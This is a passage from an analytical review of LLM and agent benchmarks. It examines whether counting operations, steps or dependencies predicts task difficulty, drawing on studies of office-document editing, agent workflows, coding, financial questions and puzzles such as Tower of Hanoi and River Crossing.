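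These models date from early 2025, and AI has become much better at mathematics since then, so the levels at which they failed are a poor guide to what current models can solve.

#### Learning from one's own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested directly whether earlier errors cause later ones. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one of the words and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the list.

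All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. A constant 99% success rate per turn would have kept it above 50% for 68 turns. The models were also less accurate on later turns than on earlier ones.

To find out why accuracy declines over a long conversation, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' previous answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct, so the length of the conversation caused some of the decline. Adding wrong answers lowered accuracy further. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when the earlier answers were correct, but they also got worse as the share of wrong answers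 increased.

When scoring is all-or-nothing and the model doesn't correct its mistakes, errors after the first don't affect the score. A loss of accuracy when all earlier steps were correct still lowers it, and makes long items harder than the error rate on short items would predict. With partial credit, errors after the first also lower the score.

Qwen3 models that reason before answering didn't show the second effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when all their earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because the models approach each turn afresh, since their written reasoning didn't refer to previous answers. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models that don't reason before answering.

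Reasoning also greatly increased how many additions a model could do in a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers. The table shows the longest sums that four reasoning models answered correctly at least 80% of the time, and the per-step success rate that *p*ⁿ would imply.

| Model | Longest sum | Implied success rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 steps | 99.99% |
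| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 steps | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 steps | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 steps | 99.81% |

All four models were released in 2025, so current ones may well manage longer sums. Even among these four, a difficulty tier that began at 300 steps would have been hard for Gemini 2.5 Pro and easy for GPT-5.

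## When operations depend on one another

Suppose a user asks an agent to centre the title of a Word report, put the date in italics, and make the word "Draft" bold. The agent can make these edits in any order, and a mistake in one doesn't affect the other two. Another user asks the agent to insert a row below the first row of a table, split the table at the new row, and make the rows in the lower table equal in height. The agent can't split the table in the right place until it has inserted the row, and it can't resize the rows in the lower table until it has made the split. If it inserts the row in the wrong place, it will probably split the table in the wrong place and resize the wrong rows.

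Both requests have an operation count of 3, but the table request also has two dependencies, which belong to what Wood called coordinative complexity.

Dependencies don't automatically make an item harder to pass. Suppose an agent gets each edit right 95% of the time, provided any edits it depends on are right. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the agent passes a three-edit item 85.7% of the time (0.95³) whether or not the edits depend on one another, because the first mistake already fails the item.

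Partial credit is lower for the dependent edits, because an early mistake in the table request also ruins the later edits. The agent averages 90.3% on the dependent edits, compared with 95% on the independent ones.

Under all-or-nothing scoring, dependencies lower the pass rate only if they make individual operations less reliable. The agent might, for example, lose track of which table is now the lower one, make the edits in the wrong order, or undo an earlier edit with a later one, as when it lines up two shapes and then rotates one of them. The best evidence would therefore come from comparing the same operations with and without dependencies, but most benchmarks compare different tasks.

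### Spreadsheets and PDFs

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *DocOps*, argue that the difficulty of longer office tasks depends on how tightly their operations are connected as well as on how many there are. Their benchmark has 210 tasks involving Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files, in four tiers:

- L1 (50 tasks) asks for a single edit.
- L2 (40 tasks) combines several operations in one file.
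- L3 (60 tasks) asks for a longer workflow in one complex file.
- L4 (60 tasks) requires the agent to combine or reconcile information from several files.

A program called a verifier checks each finished file for the required text, for content that the agent should have left alone, and for the right underlying structure, such as a working formula instead of a typed number. A person who reviewed 128 of the verifier's decisions agreed with 122 of them. The verifier also caught 174 of 180 errors that the researchers planted in correct files.

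GPT-5.5's pass rate fell from 72.5% at L1 to 23.7% at L4. These figures are averages over four setups, including one that restricts the model to a fixed set of document tools. It passed only 13.8% of all tasks with that setup and 67.1% with its best one. The fall from L1 to L4 is weak evidence about the effect of dependencies, because the higher tiers also have more operations, more complex files and, at L4, more files.

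Jiang and colleagues base their argument on differences between file formats within a tier. Averaged over all agents, Excel had the highest pass rate of the four formats at L1 but the lowest at L3 (5.8%), where PDF had the highest (23.3%). They attribute the difference to formulas, cell references and hidden sheets, which let one mistake spread through a workbook, whereas changes to PDF pages are more self-contained.

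They also report that variation between formats, measured as the standard deviation of the four pass rates divided by their average, rose from 0.120 at L1 to 0.131 at L2 and 0.436 at L3. Most of the jump from L2 to L3 comes from dividing by a smaller average. The average pass rate fell from about 40% to 16%, while the standard deviation rose only from 5 or 6 percentage points to about 7. The change in Excel's rank is better evidence than the rise in relative variation.

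#### Were the operation counts equal?

Jiang and colleagues did not match the number of operations across formats, but they labeled every task with the kinds of operation it involves, such as computation, reordering or highlighting. These labels allow a rough check. Each format has 15 tasks at L3.

| Format | Average kinds of operation per L3 task | L3 tasks that involve computation | L3 pass rate |
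|---|---|---|---|
| Excel | 5.2 | 11 of 15 | 5.8% |
| Word | 5.6 | 5 of 15 | 20.3% |
| PowerPoint | 4.5 | 6 of 15 | 12.9% |
| PDF | 3.5 | 6 of 15 | 23.3% |

The number of kinds of operation seems to explain little of the gap in pass rates between Excel and PDF tasks. Excel tasks involve more kinds on average only because three of them involve 12 or 13 each. The other twelve average 3.4, about the same as the PDF tasks. Even if every successful Excel attempt came from those twelve, their pass rate would be only 7.3%, less than a third of the PDF rate. Word tasks involve slightly more kinds of operation than Excel tasks, yet their pass rate is more than three times as high.

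So the number of kinds of operation doesn't explain Excel's poor results. The number of operations still might, because a task gets the same "computation" label whether it requires one formula or fifty. Excel tasks also involve computation much more often, and formulas may be hard to get right even when nothing else depends on them. The results fit Jiang and colleagues' explanation, but they can't separate the effect of dependencies from the effects of the amount and type of work.

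### The same edits alone and in combination

*WordEval* comes closer to a fair test because it includes the same kinds of edits alone and in combination. Park and colleagues define each edit as an "editing unit" with four parts: a condition the document must already meet, a target, an operation, and its settings. For the edit that adds labels to a chart, the condition is that the chart exists, the target is the chart, the operation is to add data labels, and the setting is their position.

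The 96 combined requests contain 319 edits. Park and colleagues link each one to single-edit items that use the same Word command. They can then check whether an agent that succeeds with an edit alone also succeeds with it in a longer request. They divide the combined requests into four classes:

- In additive requests (46), the edits are independent and can happen in any order.
- In prerequisite chains (25), an earlier edit creates something that a later one needs, such as a chart that needs labels.
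- In scope-changing requests (12), an earlier edit changes what a later one applies to. Adding a row to a table, for example, changes which rows the agent must then space evenly.
- In layout-coupled requests (13), an earlier edit affects the position or shape of something that a later edit also arranges. One request asks the agent to wrap text around a cross and then move the cross to the top centre of the page.

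The table compares the classes. Its last column gives transfer failures, Park and colleagues' term for edits that an agent got right in isolation but wrong in combination.

| Class | Average edits per request | Whole requests passed | Edits passed alone | Transfer failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 4.2–4.6 | 48% | 79.7% | 8.8% |
| Prerequisite chain | 2.0–2.7 | 42% | 70.8% | 6.5% |
| Scope-changing | 2.0–3.5 | 69% | 91.9% | 4.8% |
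| Layout-coupled | 2.5–3.8 | 46% | 90.9% | 28.1% |

Park and colleagues don't report the average number of edits in each class. The ranges above follow from the results for Opus 5, which cover 295 of the 319 edits, and from every combined request having at least two edits. They are narrow enough to show that additive requests average more edits than any other class.

Agents passed layout-coupled and additive requests about equally often, although an operation count would rank the layout-coupled ones as easier. Transfer failures were more than three times as common in layout-coupled requests as in additive ones.

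The other two kinds of dependency had no such effect. Transfer failures were slightly rarer in prerequisite chains and scope-changing requests than in additive ones. Agents passed the fewest whole requests in prerequisite chains, but the edits in that class were also the hardest on their own. Predicting failure evidently requires knowing how two edits are connected, not just that they are.

#### Luck and missing results

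Some transfer failures would occur even if combining edits had no effect. Suppose an agent gets a certain edit right 80% of the time, whether alone or combined with other edits. After passing the edit alone, the agent will still fail it in combination 20% of the time.

If every edit within a class were equally reliable, chance alone would produce transfer failures at the same rate as failures on single edits, about 20% for additive requests and 9% for layout-coupled ones. The actual rate for additive requests was well below 20%, so it is not evidence that combining independent edits made them harder. The rate for layout-coupled requests was about three times the rate expected by chance.

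These rates also leave out a third of the data. The eight agents attempted 2,552 edits in combined requests, but only 1,701 have a usable result both alone and in combination, partly because agents sometimes returned no document. If dependencies make an agent more likely to give up or run out of time, the transfer failures don't reflect that effect.

#### Four agents account for most of the failures

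Four of the eight agents in the table, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.8-27B and MiniMax M3, produced 39 of the 45 transfer failures in layout-coupled requests.

| Transfer failures | Additive | Layout-coupled |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, GPT-5.6, K3, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.8-27B, MiniMax M3 | 11.2% | 52.0% |

Layout dependencies had almost no effect on the first group but a very large effect on the second. GLM-5.2 passed every edit in eight layout-coupled requests when the edits were given separately, but it passed only two of the eight full requests. The grouping is based on these same results, which exaggerates the contrast somewhat, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. Moving layout-coupled requests into a higher tier would improve the predictions for some agents and worsen them for others.

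The kind of edit also matters. Agents always succeeded when they only had to align shapes, but they got the alignment right 73% of the time in combined requests. Agents that could rotate an object when that was the only edit succeeded only 47% of the time in combined requests. We would expect these edits in particular to suffer when another edit moves or reshapes the same object.

However, shadows did even worse, at about 30%, although a shadow is a visual effect and not a position. Some commands may therefore be likely to fail in any longer request. If layout-coupled requests contain more of these commands, dependencies only partly explain the high failure rate.

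#### Edits that fail alone but pass in combination

Across all four classes, 193 edits failed alone but passed in combination, while 143 passed alone but failed in combination. The balance depended heavily on the class. In prerequisite chains, 46 edits improved in combination and 10 got worse. In layout-coupled requests, 13 improved and 45 got worse.

Luck again explains some of this, and the scoring method explains more. Park and colleagues check only the finished document, so an edit can pass because another edit had the same effect or because no change was needed. For example, an instruction to ungroup shapes passes whenever the document contains no group, even if the agent never used the command. The most common cases involved inserting equations and adding drop caps, the large initial letters at the start of a paragraph.

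Of the 193 edits, 121 were in requests that passed as a whole. Multiplying the success rates for the separate edits would therefore sometimes overestimate how often a combined request fails. Harada and colleagues found the opposite for writing and coding instructions, where success rates measured on each instruction alone led to predictions of too few failures.

### Does the number of edits still matter?

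Opus 5 did worse on requests with many edits. The table compares its pass rates with those calculated by multiplying together a 95% chance of success for each edit. The 95% is an illustration, not a measured rate.

| Edits in the request | Requests | Passed by Opus 5 | 0.95ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53 | 88.7% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 13 | 92.3% | 85.7% |
| 4 | 11 | 81.8% | 81.5% |
| 5–6 | 13 | 69.2% | 73.5–77.4% |
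| 7 or more (average 10.2) | 6 | 66.7% | about 59% |

The two columns are fairly close, but more than half of the requests have only two edits, and the other groups are very small. Opus 5 passed four of the six longest requests. One more success would have raised its rate to 83%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 50%. Many other curves would fit these results equally well.

The results for individual edits give some further support to multiplication. When Opus 5 could make an edit alone, it also made that edit correctly in combination with others 90.9% to 96.8% of the time, and this rate did not collapse in the longest requests. Its lower pass rate on long requests seems to come mainly from having more chances to fail, rather than from each edit becoming much harder.

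The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of length from that of dependencies. The three dependent classes average at most 2.5 edits per request, so most requests with four or more edits are additive. If dependencies made the short requests harder for Opus 5, the table would understate the effect of length. This is probably a small problem for Opus 5, which had few transfer failures in any class, but it could be serious for an agent such as Qwen3.8-27B.

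### Linear and forked workflows

An item can have more operations and more dependencies without being harder. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks such as refunding a customer who was charged twice. Its benchmark, SafeActBench, includes 132 linear workflows and 132 forked ones.

In a linear workflow, each action depends on the one before it. For example, an agent might issue a refund and then send the customer a message that quotes the refund number. In a forked workflow, several actions can depend on the same one, or an action may have to wait for several others to finish. The agent can choose any order that satisfies these dependencies.

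An agent passes only if it looks up the required facts before each action, takes the right actions with the right details, and uses earlier results correctly in later steps. If it refunds the right charge without first checking that the charge was a duplicate, it fails. The table gives averages per workflow, with success averaged over five models, each run in two agent programs.

| | Linear | Forked |
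|---|---|---|
| Actions | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Dependencies between actions | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Required lookups | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| Success rate | 50.4% | 54.4% |

Forked workflows had over 50% more actions and more than twice as many dependencies than linear ones, yet their average success rate was slightly higher. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.2 did better on forked workflows in both of their agent programs, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash did worse in both of theirs. The higher average comes entirely from GLM-5.2, which gained about 20 points. Without it, the averages are 58.7% for linear workflows and 58.5% for forked ones.

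Lookups may explain why the extra actions did so little harm. If a builder counts each required lookup as an operation, the totals are almost equal, at 9.5 for linear workflows and 9.7 for forked ones. Lookups also create dependencies, because each action relies on facts the agent must find first. The table's second row leaves out these dependencies.

Agents often failed at this point. In a separate set of tasks that required only one action, agents acted before finishing the required lookups in 37% to 67% of the attempts that included an action. When agents finished the lookups first, nine of the ten combinations of model and program succeeded at least 93% of the time. Counting only actions would leave out the lookups, where agents had the most trouble.

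The linear and forked workflows are different tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that dependencies are harmless. Forked workflows may also be more forgiving because they allow some choice of order. A fairer test would use the same actions in each workflow and change only the dependencies between them.

### Programs with more than one fault

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, found that tasks with several faults were no harder than tasks with one. They added design faults to slow down seven applications, each made of many small services that communicate over a network. One fault makes a service send many small requests where one would do, and another forces all traffic through a single point. A coding agent must restore the lost speed without breaking the application. The agent scores 0 if it restores none of the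 speed and 100 if it restores all of it.

Of the 65 tasks, 35 have one fault, 28 have two and 2 have three. Nine combinations of model and agent program each attempted every task three times. They averaged 34.0 points on the tasks with one fault and 35.9 on the tasks with two or three. They restored full speed in 15.6% of attempts at the tasks with one fault and 18.0% of attempts at the others.

To allow for differences between applications, Zhang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of task within each one. Scores were higher on tasks with several faults in five of the seven applications, and the average difference across all seven was 4.3 points. If the true difference were zero, a gap at least this large would appear about 17% of the time (p = 0.170). The results therefore don't show that extra faults make a task easier, but they also don't support the idea that a higher count makes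 it harder.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that several faults give an agent more symptoms to notice and more chances to recover some of the speed. Partial credit would then raise the score even if the agent fixed only one fault. This is plausible, but partial credit can't explain why full recovery was also slightly more common.

They also point out that the faults in the combined tasks were not chosen at random. The largest gap, 19.4 points, was in an application whose combined tasks pair the two easiest faults. Among faults that appear in more than one task, average scores ranged from 21.6 for the single-point fault to 47.9 for one that makes services wait for one another. With differences this large, the choice of faults could easily hide the effect of how many there were.

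The application mattered even more. Average scores ranged from 6.1 on a banking application to 60.4 on a hotel booking system, and applications that were hard with one fault were almost always hard with several. The number of faults also predicted individual results poorly. GLM-5.2, running in the agent program OpenHands, scored 100 on a version of the banking application with two faults and 0 on a version with only one of those two faults.

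Faults can also make each other worse, so fixing only one may earn no credit. In one task, the researchers made a media application read five items from temporary storage separately instead of all at once. They also added a lock so that only one user's request could read them at a time. These changes and some unnecessary messages between services raised the average response time from 30 to 4,261 milliseconds.

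DeepSeek-V4-Pro, running in Claude Code, removed the unnecessary messages. It also found the five reads but left them unchanged because each one was "cheap". That was true of a single read, but the lock made every user wait for everyone else's reads to finish. The response time rose to 5,952 milliseconds and the agent scored 0. Nineteen other attempts at the same task combined the five reads into one and scored between 58.6 and 100.

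## Short tasks that models fail and long tasks they complete

Suppose one request has five operations, each of which a model gets right 99% of the time, and another has two, which it gets right 99% and 60% of the time. If errors are independent and the model doesn't repair them, it passes the five-operation request 95% of the time (0.99⁵) and the two-operation request 59% of the time (0.99 × 0.60). Ranking the requests by operation count would wrongly rate the five-operation request as harder.

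An operation that a model gets right 60% of the time lowers the pass rate as much as about 51 operations that it gets right 99% of the time, since ln(0.60) / ln(0.99) is about 51. Counting operations therefore measures difficulty only if the operations are similarly reliable, or if items differ enough in length to outweigh the effect of hard operations. Neither condition is safe to assume, as the gap between alignments and shadows in *WordEval* showed.

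### Questions about financial rules

*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) introduced IndiaFinBench, a benchmark of 406 questions about rules issued by India's securities regulator and central bank. Each question comes with the text needed to answer it. An annotator sorted the questions by the number of reasoning steps they require. The 160 easy questions ask for one fact from the text, the 182 medium ones involve several clauses or a calculation, and the 64 hard ones involve several regulations or complex arithmetic.

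Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of the twelve models, the first three in this table.

| Accuracy (%) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 72.5 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5 | 89.0 | 84.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 79.4 | 76.4 | 73.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 82.5 | 74.7 | 81.2 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 79.4 | 85.2 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.9 | 87.9 | 87.5 |
| Average of all twelve | 80.1 | 80.2 | 80.1 |

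Seven models did better on the hard questions than on the easy ones, and average accuracy was nearly the same on both. Accuracy varied far more with the type of question. It averaged 91.5% when models had to decide whether two passages contradict each other and 67.2% when they had to calculate something. The first figure overstates the models' ability, because a model that always answered "No" would have scored 85.5%.

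The hard tier is too small to support firm conclusions about any one model. Each question counts for 1.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval for LLaMA-3.3-70B's 11-point gain from easy to hard runs from about 2 to 21 points. That gain is probably inflated by chance, since it is the largest of twelve. For a typical model, a real fall of ten points could go unnoticed. The results are poor evidence that the hard questions are easier, but they also provide no evidence that the labels predict failure across the group.

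The scoring rule may have hidden some of the labels' effect or created some of it. The program that produced these figures compares each answer with a reference text, and it often rejected correct answers that were worded differently. A second language model, acting as judge, accepted 80% to 94% of the rejected answers, depending on the model that wrote them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy was 76.1% under the program and 94.8% under the judge, and Pall attributes the model's drop in accuracy across the tiers to the scoring rule. The judge also made mistakes. When it disagreed with another model that judged the same answers, a human reviewer agreed with the judge only 43% of the time.

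Pall suggests that a step count measures one kind of difficulty but misses another. Hard questions usually spell out the chain of amendments the model must follow, while medium ones more often depend on a single, easily overlooked qualifying clause. This is plausible, but Pall didn't test it, for instance by rewriting the medium questions to make the clause more obvious.

### Long sums with a shortcut

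In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Patil, Kumar and colleagues generated arithmetic and algebra problems that become harder in nine ways. They tried to change one feature at a time, such as the number of steps in a chain or the number of digits, and keep the other eight at their lowest settings. All seven models they tested failed every chain of 12 steps. GPT-4o Mini solved every chain of up to four steps and none of five or more.

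The same models could do other calculations that contain many more operations.

| Problem | Operations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chain that adds, subtracts or multiplies at each step | 12 | 0% for all seven models |
| Sum of 12 products, such as 3 × 2 + 6 × 5 + … | 23 | 100% for all seven |
| Sum of 26 single-digit numbers | 25 | Above 67% for all seven |
| Sum of 300 copies of one number | 299 | 100% for Claude 3.5 Haiku |

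The chains may be harder partly because their numbers are bigger, a difference that a count of operations doesn't measure. A running result could reach 500,000, whereas twelve products of single digits add up to at most 972.

Adding 300 copies of the same number one by one takes 299 additions, but a model can instead count the terms and multiply once. Patil and colleagues consider this shortcut the most plausible explanation for Claude 3.5 Haiku's perfect scores at every length from 5 terms to 300. Llama 3 8B failed from 25 terms onwards. The right operation count depends on the method the model uses, as it does for a spreadsheet task that can be completed in different ways.

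A model that multiplies still has to count the terms, but the scoring rule accepts answers within 0.5% of the correct one, so small counting errors are harmless in the longest sums. A model that counts 299 terms instead of 300 passes, while one that counts 59 instead of 60 fails. The longer sum is therefore easier for a model that multiplies but sometimes miscounts by one.

The exact percentages may be unreliable. Patil and colleagues say they used 50 problems at each level, but they report scores of 17% and 67%, which would require 8.5 and 33.5 correct answers. Those scores would fit one and four correct answers out of six, so some levels probably had far fewer problems than stated.

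The models are also old, from 2024 and 2025, and several are small. GPT-5 could already add more than 2,000 numbers in the tests by Sinha and colleagues, so the failure at 12 steps is weak evidence about current models. Shortcuts will probably remain a problem for step counts, since more capable models should be better at finding them.

### Single transactions and whole workflows

Some models appear to do better on tasks with several steps than on tasks with one. *EVM-QuestBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 models to write scripts that carry out cryptocurrency transactions on a copy of a blockchain. The benchmark has 62 tasks with a single action, such as sending 15% of a balance to someone. Another 45 are workflows of two to six steps, such as approving a token for trading and then swapping it for another.

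Thirteen of the 20 models scored higher on average on workflows than on single actions. The table shows five of the 20 models. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a round is one turn in which the model sends a transaction or checks something on the blockchain.

| Model | Single actions | Workflows | Rounds per workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 88.0 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.7 | 83.7 | 4.1 |
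| DeepSeek V3.2 | 49.5 | 80.9 | 3.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.0 | 52.6 | 5.9 |
| Devstral 2512 | 46.7 | 0.5 | 6.8 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that a model's precision on single actions is only partly related to its ability to complete workflows. They describe DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as stronger at putting steps in order, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Devstral as stronger at single actions.

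However, the two groups of tasks have different rules. On a single action, the model writes one script without seeing any result. It can earn partial credit, typically 70 points for a valid transaction that calls the right function at the right address but has the wrong effect. On a workflow, the model first makes a plan, then sees the result of each transaction and can check balances or try again. It scores nothing unless the final state is correct. If the state is correct but the model took more rounds than necessary, the score is

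100 × ideal number of steps / number of rounds used

Many models score higher on workflows, possibly because they can see results and retry. The comparison therefore doesn't show that several actions are easier than one.

The penalty for extra rounds probably also explains many of Claude Haiku 4.5's apparent failures. The model passed only 13 of the 45 workflows on average, which Yang and colleagues take as confirmation that workflows require abilities beyond single-action precision. But a workflow completed in twice the ideal number of rounds scores 50, which is below the benchmark's pass mark of 60. The model earned 2,367 points in total, and no workflow is worth more than 100, so it must have reached the correct final state in about 24 workflows or more.

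Devstral and two other models specialised in code scored near zero on workflows because they repeatedly left out required imports or structured their scripts incorrectly, errors that have little to do with the number of steps.

Comparing workflows with one another avoids the difference in rules. A six-step workflow that includes a swap, a deposit and a final check had a pass rate of 59%. A three-step workflow that approves two tokens and then uses them had a pass rate of 56%. Doubling the number of steps thus made no visible difference to the pass rate. However, the pass mark may have favoured the longer workflow, because a model can still score 60 after using up to ten rounds on six steps, but only up to five on three steps.

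### Short programs

For programming tasks, the length and complexity of the reference solution can be measured in several ways. In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) measured features such as code length and the number of function calls and branches in four benchmarks. They then gave six models one attempt at each of the 865 tasks and counted an attempt as successful only if the code passed every test.

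| Benchmark | Tasks | Average function calls in the solution | Attempts that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 378 | 2.1 | 4% |
| HumanEval | 164 | 3.1 | 11% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 148 | 11.9 | 72% |
| LiveCodeBench | 175 | 13.0 | 47% |

The two benchmarks with the simplest solutions were much easier than the others. But models failed BigCodeBench-Hard far more often than LiveCodeBench, even though BigCodeBench-Hard's solutions are about half as long on average and make slightly fewer function calls.

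In LiveCodeBench, more models tended to fail the tasks with more complex solutions. The best single measures of complexity accounted for up to 32% of the variation in failure rate. Sharifloo and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship in the other three benchmarks. HumanEval and MBPP may have had too few failures for a relationship to show. All six models solved 113 of the 164 HumanEval tasks and 318 of the 378 MBPP tasks.

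Models failed many BigCodeBench-Hard tasks, so the weak relationship there is more informative. Sharifloo and colleagues examined the 114 tasks that every model failed across the four benchmarks, 76 of which come from BigCodeBench-Hard. Many of that benchmark's instructions omit details that the tests require, such as the column names in an output file. A model can carry out every requested step correctly and still fail because it guessed a different name.

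Other failures came from mistaking a task for a more familiar one. One short HumanEval task is to determine whether a string of square brackets contains a valid sequence with at least one pair nested inside another. All six models treated it as the standard problem of checking whether brackets are balanced. Counting the steps in the correct solution doesn't measure how likely a model is to make this mistake, because the mistake is in choosing which problem to solve.

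Knowing programming conventions can also make a model fail. One BigCodeBench-Hard task asks for a program that goes through a range of network addresses. Claude Sonnet 4 skipped two special addresses, as programmers usually do, and failed, while Llama-3.3-70B followed the instruction literally and passed. Of the six models, Llama had the most failures on HumanEval and MBPP but the fewest on BigCodeBench-Hard, so BigCodeBench-Hard may partly measure whether a model makes the same assumptions as the person who wrote the tests.

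### Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing

Puzzles let researchers count the required moves exactly. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a widely debated paper from Apple, used four puzzles to test models that reason before answering.

In Tower of Hanoi, the model must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg. It may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2*ⁿ* − 1 moves. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also present.

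Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. It went wrong after about four moves in River Crossing, while in Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, its first error often came around move 100. With 12 disks, the first error came earlier, before move 50.

One likely reason is that moves are harder to find in some puzzles than in others. In Tower of Hanoi, every second move takes the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed direction, and each move in between is the only legal one that leaves that disk where it is. A model that follows this rule never has to search. In River Crossing, a model has to work out who can cross together, who can stay behind and who should bring the boat back.

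Shojaee and colleagues suggest instead that River Crossing puzzles with more than two pairs are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training. They didn't test this. They warn that computational complexity alone can't show which of two puzzles is easier for a model, and they mainly compare different sizes of the same puzzle.

#### Objections and replies

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, argued that the experiments were flawed. One objection is that the full answers to the larger puzzles do not fit within the output limit. At about 10 tokens per move (a token is a short piece of text), a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks at most. Models also sometimes cut their answers short, with a note that this was to avoid a very long answer.

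Several models did very well when Lawsen asked them for a short program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. The full solution has 32,767 moves, but the program needs only a few lines. Lawsen didn't run enough trials to estimate a reliable success rate, and writing a general method is a different task from carrying out each move. Still, the result shows how much the operation count depends on what the model has to output.

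As Lawsen acknowledges, the output limit can't explain most of the original failures, because they began before nine disks. Shojaee and colleagues make the same point in a revised version of their paper, which removes the puzzles with more than 12 disks. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the model could reach the limit.

Lawsen's other main objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three people, yet the original study counted these puzzles as failures. Shojaee and colleagues dropped them from the revised version. This doesn't affect the comparison above, since the 11-move puzzle with three pairs has a solution.

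Models given the procedure for Tower of Hanoi still failed at about the same number of disks, which suggests that they had trouble carrying out the moves, not only finding them. Lawsen's conclusion that "solution length poorly predicts problem difficulty" is right for comparisons between the two puzzles but too strong for Tower of Hanoi alone, where adding disks eventually made every tested model fail.

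#### Later results

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only River Crossing puzzles that have a solution. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time so that no single answer had to be long. The model still struggled with about eight disks or more. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and began to fail at four disks, which takes only 15 moves. They usually made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

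Systems with error control can complete much longer tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) combined several error-control methods to complete the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. A model working alone would need to get each move right about 99.99993% of the time to have a 50% chance of doing the same. The same number of moves is therefore harder to complete when nothing catches the errors.

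The clearest reversal was in River Crossing, where Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes almost 200 crossings. The solution is a simple repeating pattern in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. Each actor always travels with their own agent, so the rule about other agents is never broken.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that the hardest river-crossing puzzles they tested had four or five pairs and a boat for three, although these puzzles take far fewer crossings than some easier ones. A boat for three can't carry two pairs, so the model has to split some of them up. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with boats for two, the kind of puzzle on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed. The exact success rates are uncertain because each puzzle was attempted only ten times, but ranking the puzzles by number of crossings clearly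 gives the wrong order of difficulty.

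## Testing the count against measured difficulty and other predictors

The river-crossing puzzles show that an operation count can put tasks in the wrong order. A few wrong rankings don't make it useless, though, because a benchmark builder mainly needs the count to be right across many items. From the weakest test to the strongest, a builder can check whether:

- accuracy falls from each difficulty tier to the next
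- models fail individual items more often when those items have higher counts
- a prediction based on the count works for new items
- the count improves a prediction that already uses other features, such as the length of the instruction

### From tier averages to new items

Comparing average accuracy across tiers is easy and catches the worst labels. The labels on the financial-rules questions in IndiaFinBench fail even this test, since average accuracy was almost the same on the easy and hard questions. But even when average accuracy is clearly lower on the hard tier, the labels can be unreliable for individual items. Suppose the average pass rate is 70% for easy items and 50% for hard ones, and pass rates in each tier follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A randomly chosen "hard" item will then be easier than a randomly chosen "easy" one about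 a quarter of the time.

A rank correlation uses every item instead of the tier averages. Kendall's version compares all pairs of items. It is the share of pairs in which the item with the higher count also has the higher failure rate, minus the share in which that item has the lower failure rate. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for no relation and −1 for a complete reversal. Many items have the same count, so a builder should use a form that allows for ties.

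Failure rates also need to be estimated from enough attempts. If agents fail an item half the time in the long run, a failure rate based on eight independent attempts has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. This noise scrambles the ranking of items of similar difficulty, so even a good count seems to predict difficulty less well than it does.

The correlation can also be inflated if a benchmark builder tries several counting rules and keeps the one that best matches the results, because that choice partly fits chance. Builders can avoid this by setting some items aside before choosing the rule, then testing it on those items. Near-copies, such as items made from one template, should all go on the same side of the split. Otherwise the rule is tested on items much like the ones used to choose it.

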